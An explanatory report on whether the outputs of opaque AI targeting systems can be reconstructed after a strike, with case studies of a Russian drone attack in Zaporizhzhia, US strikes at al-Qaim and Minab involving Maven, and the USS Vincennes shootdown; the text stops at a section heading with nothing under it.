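# Can the decision of a black-box targeting system be reconstructed after the fact?

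## What is a black-box targeting system, and what does it mean to reconstruct its decision?

A black-box targeting system is a military system that finds or ranks possible targets using software whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose steps between them they cannot follow. The software is usually a deep neural network, a program that engineers train on many examples instead of writing its rules themselves. Such networks detect vehicles, weapons and people in drone and satellite images. The United States Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply them to its surveillance footage.

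When a strike kills the wrong people, investigators still look for wreckage, orders, recordings and witnesses, but part of what they want to know may now lie in a calculation that lasted a few hundredths of a second. Reconstructing the decision means establishing afterwards, from whatever evidence survives, how the strike came about and what part that calculation played. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, insist that machines do not decide or choose anything and only "execute processes". That seems right. The decision to attack belongs to the people who built, set, switched on or followed the system, and the network's output is one input to it.

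### From the camera to the strike

In an invented example, a drone films a flatbed truck on a country road, carrying gas cylinders laid lengthwise in a steel rack. The targeting system gives the truck a score of 0.91 for "rocket launcher", above the threshold of 0.80, and a missile destroys the truck some minutes later.

The chain begins at the sensor, which turns light into a grid of numbers. From the drone's height, the truck may cover only 80 by 25 pixels. Preprocessing software then crops the frame, shrinks it to the size the network accepts and evens out the brightness, often after the radio link has compressed the picture. Each of these steps can lose detail, so the valves on the cylinders, which anyone at the roadside would recognise, may not be visible in the image the network receives.

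The network comes next. A classifier assigns an image, or part of one, to one of a fixed list of classes. A detector also gives the object's position, usually as a box. For the box around the truck, the network scores every class on its list: 0.91 for "rocket launcher", 0.06 for "cargo truck", and a total of 0.03 for the rest.

A score of 0.91 means a 91 per cent chance that the object is a launcher only if the developers have checked that about 91 in every 100 objects with that score are launchers, and then only for pictures like the ones they checked. Usually they have not done this. In one common design, the network computes a raw number z for each class, and the software divides e^z for that class by the sum of e^z over all classes, so the scores always add up to one. A lead of about 2.7 in the raw numbers makes the score for "rocket launcher" about fifteen times the score for "cargo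 truck". If the list has no class for trucks with gas cylinders, the software still divides the full total among the classes it does have.

The threshold is the score above which the system acts on a detection or shows it to an operator. Somebody chose 0.80 as a balance between missed launchers and false alarms. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would not have flagged the truck. A tracker then joins the boxes from successive frames into one moving object, so the system can follow the truck behind a row of trees. Depending on the design, the tracker may keep the label "rocket launcher" even when later frames score lower.

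A good deal can therefore go wrong outside the network. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarizes the studies of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which treat autonomous weapons as "systems of systems" that join algorithms to sensors, controls and interfaces. An investigator who examined only the network's weights would miss the lost valves, the closed list of classes and the person who picked 0.80.

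### On a screen or in the weapon

The chain can end in an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In such a weapon, the label goes to the guidance system, and the missile flies at the truck. In a decision-support system, the label goes to a screen, and people decide whether to attack. Such software may propose or rank targets. According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, it may also calculate an attack's expected collateral damage.

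The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) places autonomous weapons in the execution phase of a mission and decision support across several phases of targeting, but adds that the line between them can blur in practice. An operator with four seconds to approve a target marked on a screen, for instance, would formally make the decision but might have little time to assess it.

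Wood and Rebera consider the same opaque object identifier in both settings, where it wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human has to act next, that human looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and does not act on the error. In an autonomous weapon, the same error leads to an engagement, possibly beyond radio range, where nobody can stop it. The comparison assumes that the human checks the footage properly, which is doubtful. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and to the difficulty of spotting a wrong output when nobody can tell how the system arrived at it.

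For a later investigation, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ mainly in where evidence of the human choices can be found. With a decision-support system, investigators can ask the operator what the video showed and what the label contributed. With an autonomous weapon, people may have made their choices hours or months earlier, when they set the target list, the permitted area and the threshold, and when they gave the order to activate.

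### Why nobody can read the rule

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, then adds up the results and a constant. It usually passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise: output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The first layer takes in pixels, and every later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it.

The weights start out random. In training, developers feed in a labelled picture, measure how far the scores are from the correct label, work out which way to change each weight to narrow the gap, and shift all the weights slightly in that direction. They repeat this over very many pictures. Nobody specifies that a launcher has tubes. The weights can come to reflect anything that separates the classes in the training pictures, which may be the tubes or the dirt tracks on which an army photographed its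 launchers. A feature like the dirt tracks, which goes with a class in the training data but doesn't define it, is called a shortcut.

Image networks commonly have tens of millions of weights. Someone who read 25 million of them at one per second, without sleeping, would finish after about 289 days and would then know a great many decimals. No single weight stands for a tube or a truck; each plays some part in the scores for countless different pictures. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, grant that one could print out all the weights, and all the intermediate results for a given picture, and call that an explanation. They consider it neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. (Nor is this peculiar to neural networks. Sheh and Monteath note that a decision tree, a model made of if-then rules, can break up a boundary as simple as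 y = x into a multitude of rules that are about as informative as weights.)

The system's behaviour is also hard to bound from outside. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes to a deep network's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, and typically no formal theory guarantees how the network behaves. The system could give noticeably different scores to two frames of the truck taken a twenty-fifth of a second apart.

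### Secrecy, complexity and linked models

People call a system a black box for several reasons, which need different remedies. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025), which builds on Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, names proprietary technology and the complexity of the models. Armed forces have another reason for secrecy. Miklai explains in *Black Box paradox* that disclosing how a system works could show an adversary which weaknesses to exploit. Secrecy limits who may examine a system, and a court order or the use of a cleared investigator can lift that limit for at least some people.

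A system can remain opaque because of its complexity even when everyone has access to it. Wood and Rebera, following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, separate systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. If a system is opaque in practice, a competent engineer may fail to understand it because it has too many weights and connections, or because the developers retrain it every few weeks and a new version arrives before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. A system is opaque in principle if no human could be in a position to understand it, for instance because nobody can identify what its layers mean. "Opaque in principle" may be too strong for an image network with fixed weights, since every multiplication can be inspected. People still lack a translation of those multiplications into words like "tube" and "road", and how much of that translation research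 can supply is an open question.

A targeting system may also chain several models together. Suppose one model predicts from phone data which roads a rocket unit uses, the image network scores vehicles on those roads, and another model ranks the results for the commander. The ICRC's *Algorithms of war* (2023) warns that when layers of analysis accumulate, finding the source of an error in the final output becomes almost impossible, because a small inadequacy in one result skews the next. Spazian and colleagues add that hidden interactions between components can produce feedback loops. For example, once the truck's label is in a database, it might raise the suspicion attached to its road and so push the next truck up the ranking. The engineers might understand each model fairly well and still be unable to trace the error, unless somebody had recorded what each model passed to the next.

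### Five levels of reconstruction

"Why did the system hit the truck?" bundles together at least five questions, and different evidence answers each of them.

| Level | Question about the truck | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What did the missile hit, when, and whom did it kill? | Wreckage, weapon fragments, video, satellite pictures, witnesses |
| Input | What did the network receive? | The stored frame after preprocessing, with the settings in force |
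| Computation | What did the network calculate from it? | Logged scores; the same model version, run again on the stored frame |
| Cause | What in the picture and in the network produced the 0.91? | Tests on altered copies of the frame; the training data; study of the network's interior |
| Justification | Did the people involved have sufficient grounds to attack? | Orders, messages, interviews, other intelligence, the estimate of civilian harm, earlier test results |

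Investigators can often establish what happened without examining the software. Burst cylinders and no trace of rockets show that the truck was not a launcher, but they do not show that a network was involved in the strike.

A saved copy of the operator's screen is weak evidence of the network's input, because the video the operator watched and the frame the network received may differ in size, compression and brightness. If investigators have the right frame and the right version of the model, they can attempt a replay, which means running the model again on that frame. If the result is 0.91 again, they have good evidence of what the network computed on the day, but the replay doesn't explain why it computed that value.

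To find the cause, they can run a counterfactual test, which means changing one thing in the frame and running the model again. Suppose they paint out the cylinders and the score drops to 0.22. They then restore the cylinders, replace the dirt road with asphalt, and get 0.74. Both features helped cause the alert. The cylinders account for most of the score, but without the dirt road it would have stayed below 0.80. A report that mentioned only the cylinders would be accurate but incomplete, and developers relying on it would fix only part of the problem.

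Sheh and Monteath distinguish two kinds of explanation that matter at this level. An attribute explanation identifies which features of the current image affected the decision, and perhaps how. A model explanation covers how the network came to depend on those features, for example because the training set contained thousands of launchers on dirt roads and no civilian truck with a cylindrical load. Their example is an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want the model explanation too, because it may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

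Sheh and Monteath also distinguish explanations by where they come from. An introspective explanation draws on the process that produced the output and preserves its meaning in terms people can use. A post-hoc rationalisation comes from a separate process that observes the system from outside and finds an account that fits. They describe a continuum between the two. They point out that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, but only one matches the underlying process. A reader may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have. This hardly matters for a service robot that took an odd route, and there Sheh and Monteath would accept a merely plausible account, but for forensic work they want introspective explanations. Their paper dates from 2018, so it is no guide to current methods, but the distinction still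 applies. Most methods people would use after a strike on the truck produce explanations after the output, by a separate procedure, and it takes evidence to show that such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what in fact produced the output.

Research on other kinds of AI draws similar distinctions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which covers agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps), separates records that let an auditor recover the order of the steps from records that let someone re-run one step with a change. It holds that the question "which component caused this" has an answer only with the second kind. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also treats recovering evidence and attributing causes as separate phases, and calls attribution "interpretive". *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) reports that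 a record-keeping framework reached 98.1 per cent "decision reconstructability" over 500 simulated decision cycles. It also finds that methods which assign weight to input features lack the structure for reconstructing a whole decision. Someone investigating the truck would need a log of who passed what to whom, to account for the operator's part, as well as an explanation of the 0.91, which even a perfect log would not provide.

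### When cause and justification come apart

Suppose the investigators establish beyond dispute that the combination of cylinders and a dirt road caused the system's decision. That explanation excuses nobody. If the operator had twenty minutes of video showing the driver delivering cylinders to houses along the road, the attack lacked grounds regardless of what happened inside the network.

An attack may be unjustified even if the truck is a real launcher and the system scored it highly because of its tubes, as the developers intended. The launcher might be standing against the wall of a full clinic. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) makes the general point that a system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking into account whether civilians are nearby. The cause of a score helps show what the object is, but whether people may attack it also depends on many other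 facts.

An attack can also be justified when nobody can explain the network's score. Suppose the truck is a launcher that a patrol watched firing an hour earlier. Nobody can tell why the network scored it 0.91, and the dust could well have been the reason. The patrol's report still supports the attack by itself.

The Forge, an Australian defence website, has published a contrary view that the standards of justification required by military ethics are at risk if commanders cannot explain why an AI system reached its conclusion. That is too sweeping for the case of the launcher with the patrol, but it is a serious concern where the commander had only the score, with no patrol and no useful video. The commander's justification then depends on whether there was good reason to rely on the system.

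Holland Michel (2020), in the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for intelligible reasons. A network can be predictable without being understandable. Wood argues that people can come to trust the capability and reliability of an opaque system if it works as intended across a great many test conditions, much as they trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* addresses the separate question of whether test results can legally stand in for an explanation.

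A system's predictability holds only for particular conditions. Spazian and colleagues report that neither quality is static or universally measurable, and that both depend on the user and the surroundings. Suppose the network classified 97 of 100 test vehicles correctly, all of them in open country. If it relied partly on dirt roads to do so, that accuracy does not carry over to a paved town, and people could have foreseen this only with some understanding of the cause. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, describes failures of autonomous systems that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A commander can weigh a known error rate before a strike. An investigator who already knows that this truck carried gas can use the same rate to judge how risky it was to rely on the score, but not to find out what produced the score.

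## What have investigators reconstructed after real strikes?

For the invented truck, investigators might still have the stored frame and the model that scored it, but published accounts of three real strikes mention neither a stored frame nor a score. After a Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, investigators worked mainly from wreckage. For an American air strike at al-Qaim, Iraq, the evidence on the software is a set of official statements that are hard to reconcile. For the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that evidence is largely what officials have told reporters about an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released.

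### Zaporizhzhia: a drone with no antennas

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, 19, an accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* published an investigation of the attack on 24 August. According to the news site Meduza (2026), it relies on findings from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Ukraine is a party to the war, and outsiders have checked only a small part of this evidence. Reporters photographed the computer modules inside two recovered drones. The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars.

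Unlike the missile in the invented example, this drone apparently hit something other than the object its software had labelled. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that operators launched the drone towards the gas station, but an apartment block stood in the way, and the drone hit its wall and exploded close to people who had taken cover underneath. Investigators therefore have to explain the failed approach as well as the choice of target, and to explain the approach they would need data from the flight controls.

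Sorted by level and by how firmly anyone knows it, the evidence looks like this:

| Finding | Basis | Level |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion beside the gas station killed three people | Recovered: the scene, the victims, wreckage | Event |
| No operator steered the drone at the end | Inferred from missing antennas and radio silence | Event |
| The module held terrain images | Recovered, according to Ukrainian officials | Input, in part: these are reference pictures, not what the camera saw |
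| The code showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise | Claimed by Ukrainian experts who examined it | Computation, in part: what the software could do |
| The software chose the final target on this flight | Inferred from the items above | Computation |
| That target was a propane tank | Inferred from the code and the location | Computation |
| Camera frames, scores, threshold | None reported | Input and computation |
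| What in the picture produced the choice | None reported | Cause |

The first evidence for autonomy is that investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian air defence officials also said that none of the roughly six drones in the group gave off radio signals. Without a radio link, a pilot could not have picked a target by radio in the last seconds. But missing antennas would also fit a drone that flies to preset coordinates or takes its commands through a fibre-optic cable. The camera and the computer make those alternatives less likely but don't exclude them, because a drone may carry both only to navigate. The terrain images were there for navigation, since the software could compare them with the view below to stay on course. The code is the only direct evidence of whether the software selected targets, and it has been described by the Ukrainian side alone.

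Ukrainian analysts had reasoned in much the same way about an earlier Russian drone, the V2U. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites the V2U's missing communication parts, its onboard computing and its behaviour on the battlefield, including independent target selection and groups that used visual markings to coordinate. Behaviour is valuable evidence because preset coordinates cannot explain why a drone turns towards a vehicle that has just arrived. The accounts of the Zaporizhzhia attack describe no such behaviour in the Molniya's last seconds.

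It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Three outlets retell the same newspaper article but give different accounts. Meduza cites Ukrainian officials as saying that the unencrypted computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware refers to modules from "this attack", which involved several drones, and from intact test drones. The Insider places the Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Officials showed reporters two drones, but neither was the one that killed the three people, and the article does not mention that drone's wreckage. If the code came from another drone, investigators have to assume that the fatal one carried the same version. That is a reasonable guess for drones in one wave. It is less safe in a test campaign, which Ukraine says Russia had been running over the city since May, because testing can involve changing the software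 between flights.

The claim about propane tanks has even weaker support. Meduza offers them as an example of what such a drone might select, and Tom's Hardware describes software trained on "objects such as propane tanks". The Insider says simply that the system was trained to recognise propane tanks. Even a confirmed list of the object classes used in training would identify the target only if just one object at the gas station matched it. If the list also included fuel trucks, and one was parked at the pumps, investigators could not tell from the list whether the drone was flying at the truck or the tanks. Running the last camera frames through the same model might show which, if the frames survived the explosion.

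The claim became even more definite as others repeated it. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported only what "experts believe". The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists the strike among the first "confirmed" cases and describes the drone as selecting and striking the gas station by itself. In the fuller accounts, people selected the gas station and the drone hit a wall. A researcher who counted autonomous killings from that register would repeat both mistakes.

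People entered the destination for these drones, a gas station in a city, although Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told *The New York Times* that "machines are making decisions to strike." They sent the drones with an experimental system on board and could not call them back. Whether they had sufficient grounds to do so depends on their orders and on what they had learned from earlier test flights. No published evidence covers either, and data recovered from a Jetson Orin computer probably wouldn't.

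### Did a known group of developers write the software?

A possible lead on the software's origin appeared in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, who used Anthropic's Claude models to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. They called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". They trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine scraped from the internet, and divided its classes into "enemy" and "friendly". The classes included "person". The onboard model could select a target and order the detonation without a human.

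Nothing Anthropic reports connects this team with the Molniya or with Zaporizhzhia, and several details suggest there is no connection. The team was building for first-person-view drones, which are small and normally flown by a pilot wearing video goggles. It began work in mid-May 2026, and Russia is thought to have started AI-guided Molniya flights that same month. Anthropic saw the code run in simulation and on development boards, and mentions no flight. The team claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence, which Anthropic could not verify, so there could conceivably be a link through a common customer, but there is no evidence for one.

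The case is still useful for comparison, because Anthropic had a kind of evidence that the investigators in Zaporizhzhia lacked. The code in a wreck may reveal the list of classes. It will hardly ever contain the training pictures, which stay with the developers. Anthropic could see where the footage came from and how the team had labelled it, and that is most of what one needs for a model explanation, the account of how a network came to depend on the features it uses. (It happened to see this only because the team wrote its software with a commercial AI service.)

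### Al-Qaim: nobody can say whether an algorithm took part

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that killed three American personnel in Jordan. One strike, at al-Qaim in western Iraq, hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Independent*, identified him. His brother Anmar described finding the remains. The US military had already admitted one civilian death in the night's strikes, and a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025 had gone to the family. The main facts of the strike are therefore not in dispute.

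The evidence that AI was used comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Later that February she told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* reports her saying that algorithms from Project Maven had helped narrow down the targets for the strikes of 2 February. She said the military used the algorithms to find potential targets, not to verify targets or deploy weapons, and that a human checked every step involving AI.

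Airwars put the question to CENTCOM two years later, and a spokesperson said a "comprehensive internal investigation" had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

Airwars calls the second statement an apparent contradiction of the first. The two can both be true if the investigators never looked for AI. How much "no indication" should count depends on how likely the file would be to mention AI if the targeting team had used it. In odds form:

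odds of AI use after reading the file = odds before × P(no mention | AI used) ÷ P(no mention | AI not used)

A file that doesn't mention AI is strong evidence that none was used only if files usually record AI use. In an example where the probability of AI use is 50 per cent beforehand and files never mention AI when none was used, the lack of a mention lowers that probability to about 5 per cent if files record AI use 95 times out of 100. If they record it 5 times out of 100, the probability falls only to about 49 per cent. American files seem closer to the second case. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments, including some of the more than 1,000 released to *The New York Times* in 2022, and found that they have not examined the technology used to select targets. The al-Rawi investigation may have been an exception, but CENTCOM did not elaborate.

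Taken literally, the "no way of knowing" statement concerns only whether this strike was one of Moore's 85. That uncertainty is surprising, because Moore was talking about the strikes of 2 February and the spokesperson dated the al-Rawi strike to the same day. Perhaps the military keeps no list that connects the targets its algorithms suggested with the targets its aircraft hit. But even if the strike was one of the 85, that would prove less than the headlines suggest, because Moore spoke about the night's targets as a group. Her words would still be true if an algorithm found rocket launchers at one site while analysts found the car at al-Qaim by other means.

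Even proof that an algorithm had flagged the car would not show that the algorithm made an error. Al-Rawi was standing a few metres from the car. If the car was what the military took it for, the algorithm identified it correctly, and the failure was in deciding to strike with him so close, or in not noticing him. Moore's assurance that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off" covers wrong labels, but not an unseen bystander near a correctly labelled car.

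Records of later strikes may fill part of this gap. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If the strike file includes that disclosure, an investigator can at least learn that AI was involved.

### What Maven is, and how accurate

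The name Maven refers to two things that news reports often confuse. Project Maven produced computer-vision algorithms that look for vehicles, buildings and people in satellite pictures, video and radar. Whitworth's former agency now runs them. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir, combines such detections with other intelligence and lets staff plan strikes on one screen. Whitworth put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody writes down reasons at that pace, so an investigator who later examines a given target will mostly find what the software stored.

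The available accuracy figures for Maven are old, and its algorithms may have improved a good deal since. Military Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The last figure comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Airwars gives the same "below 30%" for desert terrain like that of western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change how the ground looks.

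More seriously for an investigator, a single percentage does not show how far to trust an alert. Suppose a desert contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are rocket launchers, and "60 per cent" means the software finds 6 of the 10. (The published figure doesn't come with a definition.) If the software also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other 990 vehicles, it produces about 20 false alerts, and only 6 alerts in 26 are right. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent, it produces about one false alert, and 6 in 7 are right. Both systems could be called "60 per cent accurate", but only the second would have given an officer decent evidence to act on.

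A system's own confidence scores do not fill this gap. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. If investigators of a strike had recovered a logged score of 0.90 from that system, they would have known exactly what it computed, but without the test results they would have badly overestimated the case for attacking.

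### Minab: an old record and a missed correction

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March, while Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran later reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the morning from video, open-source material, human rights reports and interviews. An American official told the agency that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site.

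The key input in this case was a database entry, not the output of an image classifier. The entry still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The site had once been part of a Guard compound. According to Military Times, Amnesty International used satellite pictures to date the wall separating the school from the compound to between 2013 and 2016. The school later had its own website.

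In September, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, based on officials familiar with it. According to The New Indian Express's summary of that account, an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the old classification stayed in place. The Decoder cites a *Los Angeles Times* report of the same two failures, the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems, though that report may have the same sources as Bloomberg's. The wall and the playground are visible in satellite pictures, so at least the mismatch between the site and the alleged entry does not depend on anonymous officials.

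Investigators have therefore reconstructed the inputs to the Minab strike better than those to the other two, which is unusual for a case with so much secrecy. A database record remains after the decision it informed, and an ordinary reader can understand what was wrong with it. However, the early and later accounts differ on the part AI played.

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the view of former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, who described how the United States handles targets selected long in advance. Futurism relayed preliminary findings from *The New York Times* that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, and that investigators were still examining whether any AI model was to blame. The September account gives Palantir's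 platform a larger role. According to Hindustan Times, some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on the platform and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day.

| Question | Accounts from March | Account from September |
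|---|---|---|
| Why did the military misidentify the site? | Outdated data; analysts missed the school or did not add it to the database | Outdated entry; the 2019 correction sat in an unconnected system |
| How did it become a target for 28 February? | Probably from a list that the military had compiled over decades | Maven recommended it, working from the old entry |
| Who might have caught the error? | Human reviewers in the last 24 to 48 hours, who could request a computer-vision check | Human reviewers, some of whom expected Maven to notice |
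| Who is talking? | Mostly former officials, on usual practice; people briefed on early findings | People involved in the internal inquiry |

The accounts agree on the root of the error, and they may disagree about Maven less than it appears from the headlines. "Recommended" could mean that the software took a site from the existing list and moved it into the first day's attack. In that case, people chose the target years earlier, and Maven influenced when it was hit and how much time anyone had to recheck it. The word could also mean that the software proposed a site nobody had considered, but that is implausible for an old Guard compound.

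A counterfactual test would separate these readings by asking whether the missiles would still have hit the school that morning without Maven. They might have, since the site was on the list and the entry was wrong. Or a slower staff, working by hand, might have got through only some of the more than 1,000 targets and left this one for later, when somebody would have compared new pictures with old ones. To answer, an investigator would need the order in which the platform ranked its targets and the times at which people opened and approved them, none of which is public. General descriptions of Maven help little, because they cover what it could have done with the Minab entry and not what it did. In Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, for example, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explains that Maven merged radar signals, images and communications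 into one picture, matched targets with the units best placed to strike them, and generated plans of attack.

Reliance is a different kind of cause, and investigators can establish it without opening any software because it concerns what people believed. If an officer skipped a check because she assumed that Maven had made it, her testimony is good evidence. The inquiry did interview service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data fed into the platform or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing shows its software caused the error. That could be true and reliance could still be a cause, because a platform may work exactly as its contract requires and still contribute to a disaster if the people using it think it does more. Hindustan Times also cites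 a source who told Bloomberg that Palantir built tools after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that the platform did not do so adequately before, but it is not an admission of fault and does not show that anybody had told staff to expect such a function.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true if someone had asked the software to look. His sources said that a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally request a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, and that it was unclear whether anyone had done so here. A reviewer with the outdated entry would have seen no anomaly and so would have had no reason to request the comparison.

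The same dependence weakens the human safeguards. The New Indian Express reports that the site's reviewers included intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders, and that confidence in the site's military status stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching the error, they would all miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). If all five relied on one database entry, the chance that they would all miss it would be close to 50 per cent. A civilian-harm specialist might have brought in other information, but CENTCOM had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and according to the officials no member of the team examined the site.

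Officials told *The New York Times* in March that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the inquiry might find about AI. This is better read as a defensible position on who is responsible for the strike. It cannot be a finding about causes, since the inquiry into them was still going on. David Petraeus, the retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. This was his own assessment, and it is consistent with Bloomberg's account, which does not claim that software ordered or carried out the attack.

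As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, which began in March. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites officials who said the report had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Without the text, readers cannot tell whether "over-reliance on AI" summarises the platform's logs or the opinions of people the investigators interviewed.

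## What must be recorded, and can the decision be replayed?

Nobody has published a recording of what the software received or calculated before the strikes at al-Qaim and Zaporizhzhia, so two older events better show how much a good record would help. In 1988 an American warship recorded its radar data while its crew shot down an airliner, and in 2018 a self-driving test car logged the labels it assigned to a woman in the seconds before it killed her.

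### USS Vincennes: four sailors and a tape

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's tactical information coordinator first reported that the aircraft was losing altitude 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Three other members of the watch supported him, but it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently.

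The tapes contradicted all four. The ship's Aegis system connects a radar to computers that track aircraft and control the weapons. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says these computers copied the signals they received and processed onto magnetic tape. Investigators could see from the tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily on a nearly constant heading. It was also flying far slower than the 450 knots the crew had estimated, according to an ABC report relayed in the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. The US Department of Defense accepted the sensor data as accurate and put the airliner above 13,000 feet when the ship fired.

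That settled what the aircraft did, but not why four sailors believed the opposite. The investigators admitted they could not satisfactorily reconcile the reports with the data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led them, pointed to stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a more mechanical explanation. The crew knew the airliner as track 4474. The computer then changed the airliner's track number to 4131, which came from another American ship, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

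If this is right, somebody gave Rogers a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. But this explanation does not obviously account for all of the coordinator's reports, unless he was reading the same track. To check it, an investigator would need to know what the radar received and which track each sailor had selected at each moment. A similar gap affects the label "F-14", which a supervisor announced after reading a military transponder code that the airliner was not sending. The US Department of Defense suspected that he had left his equipment set to the airfield's range, where it could have picked up another aircraft.

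Even a complete log of screens and settings would not have shown how Rogers interpreted the information. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude report was probably not decisive, but conceded that nobody could be sure how it had affected the decision.

### Tempe: a label for every moment

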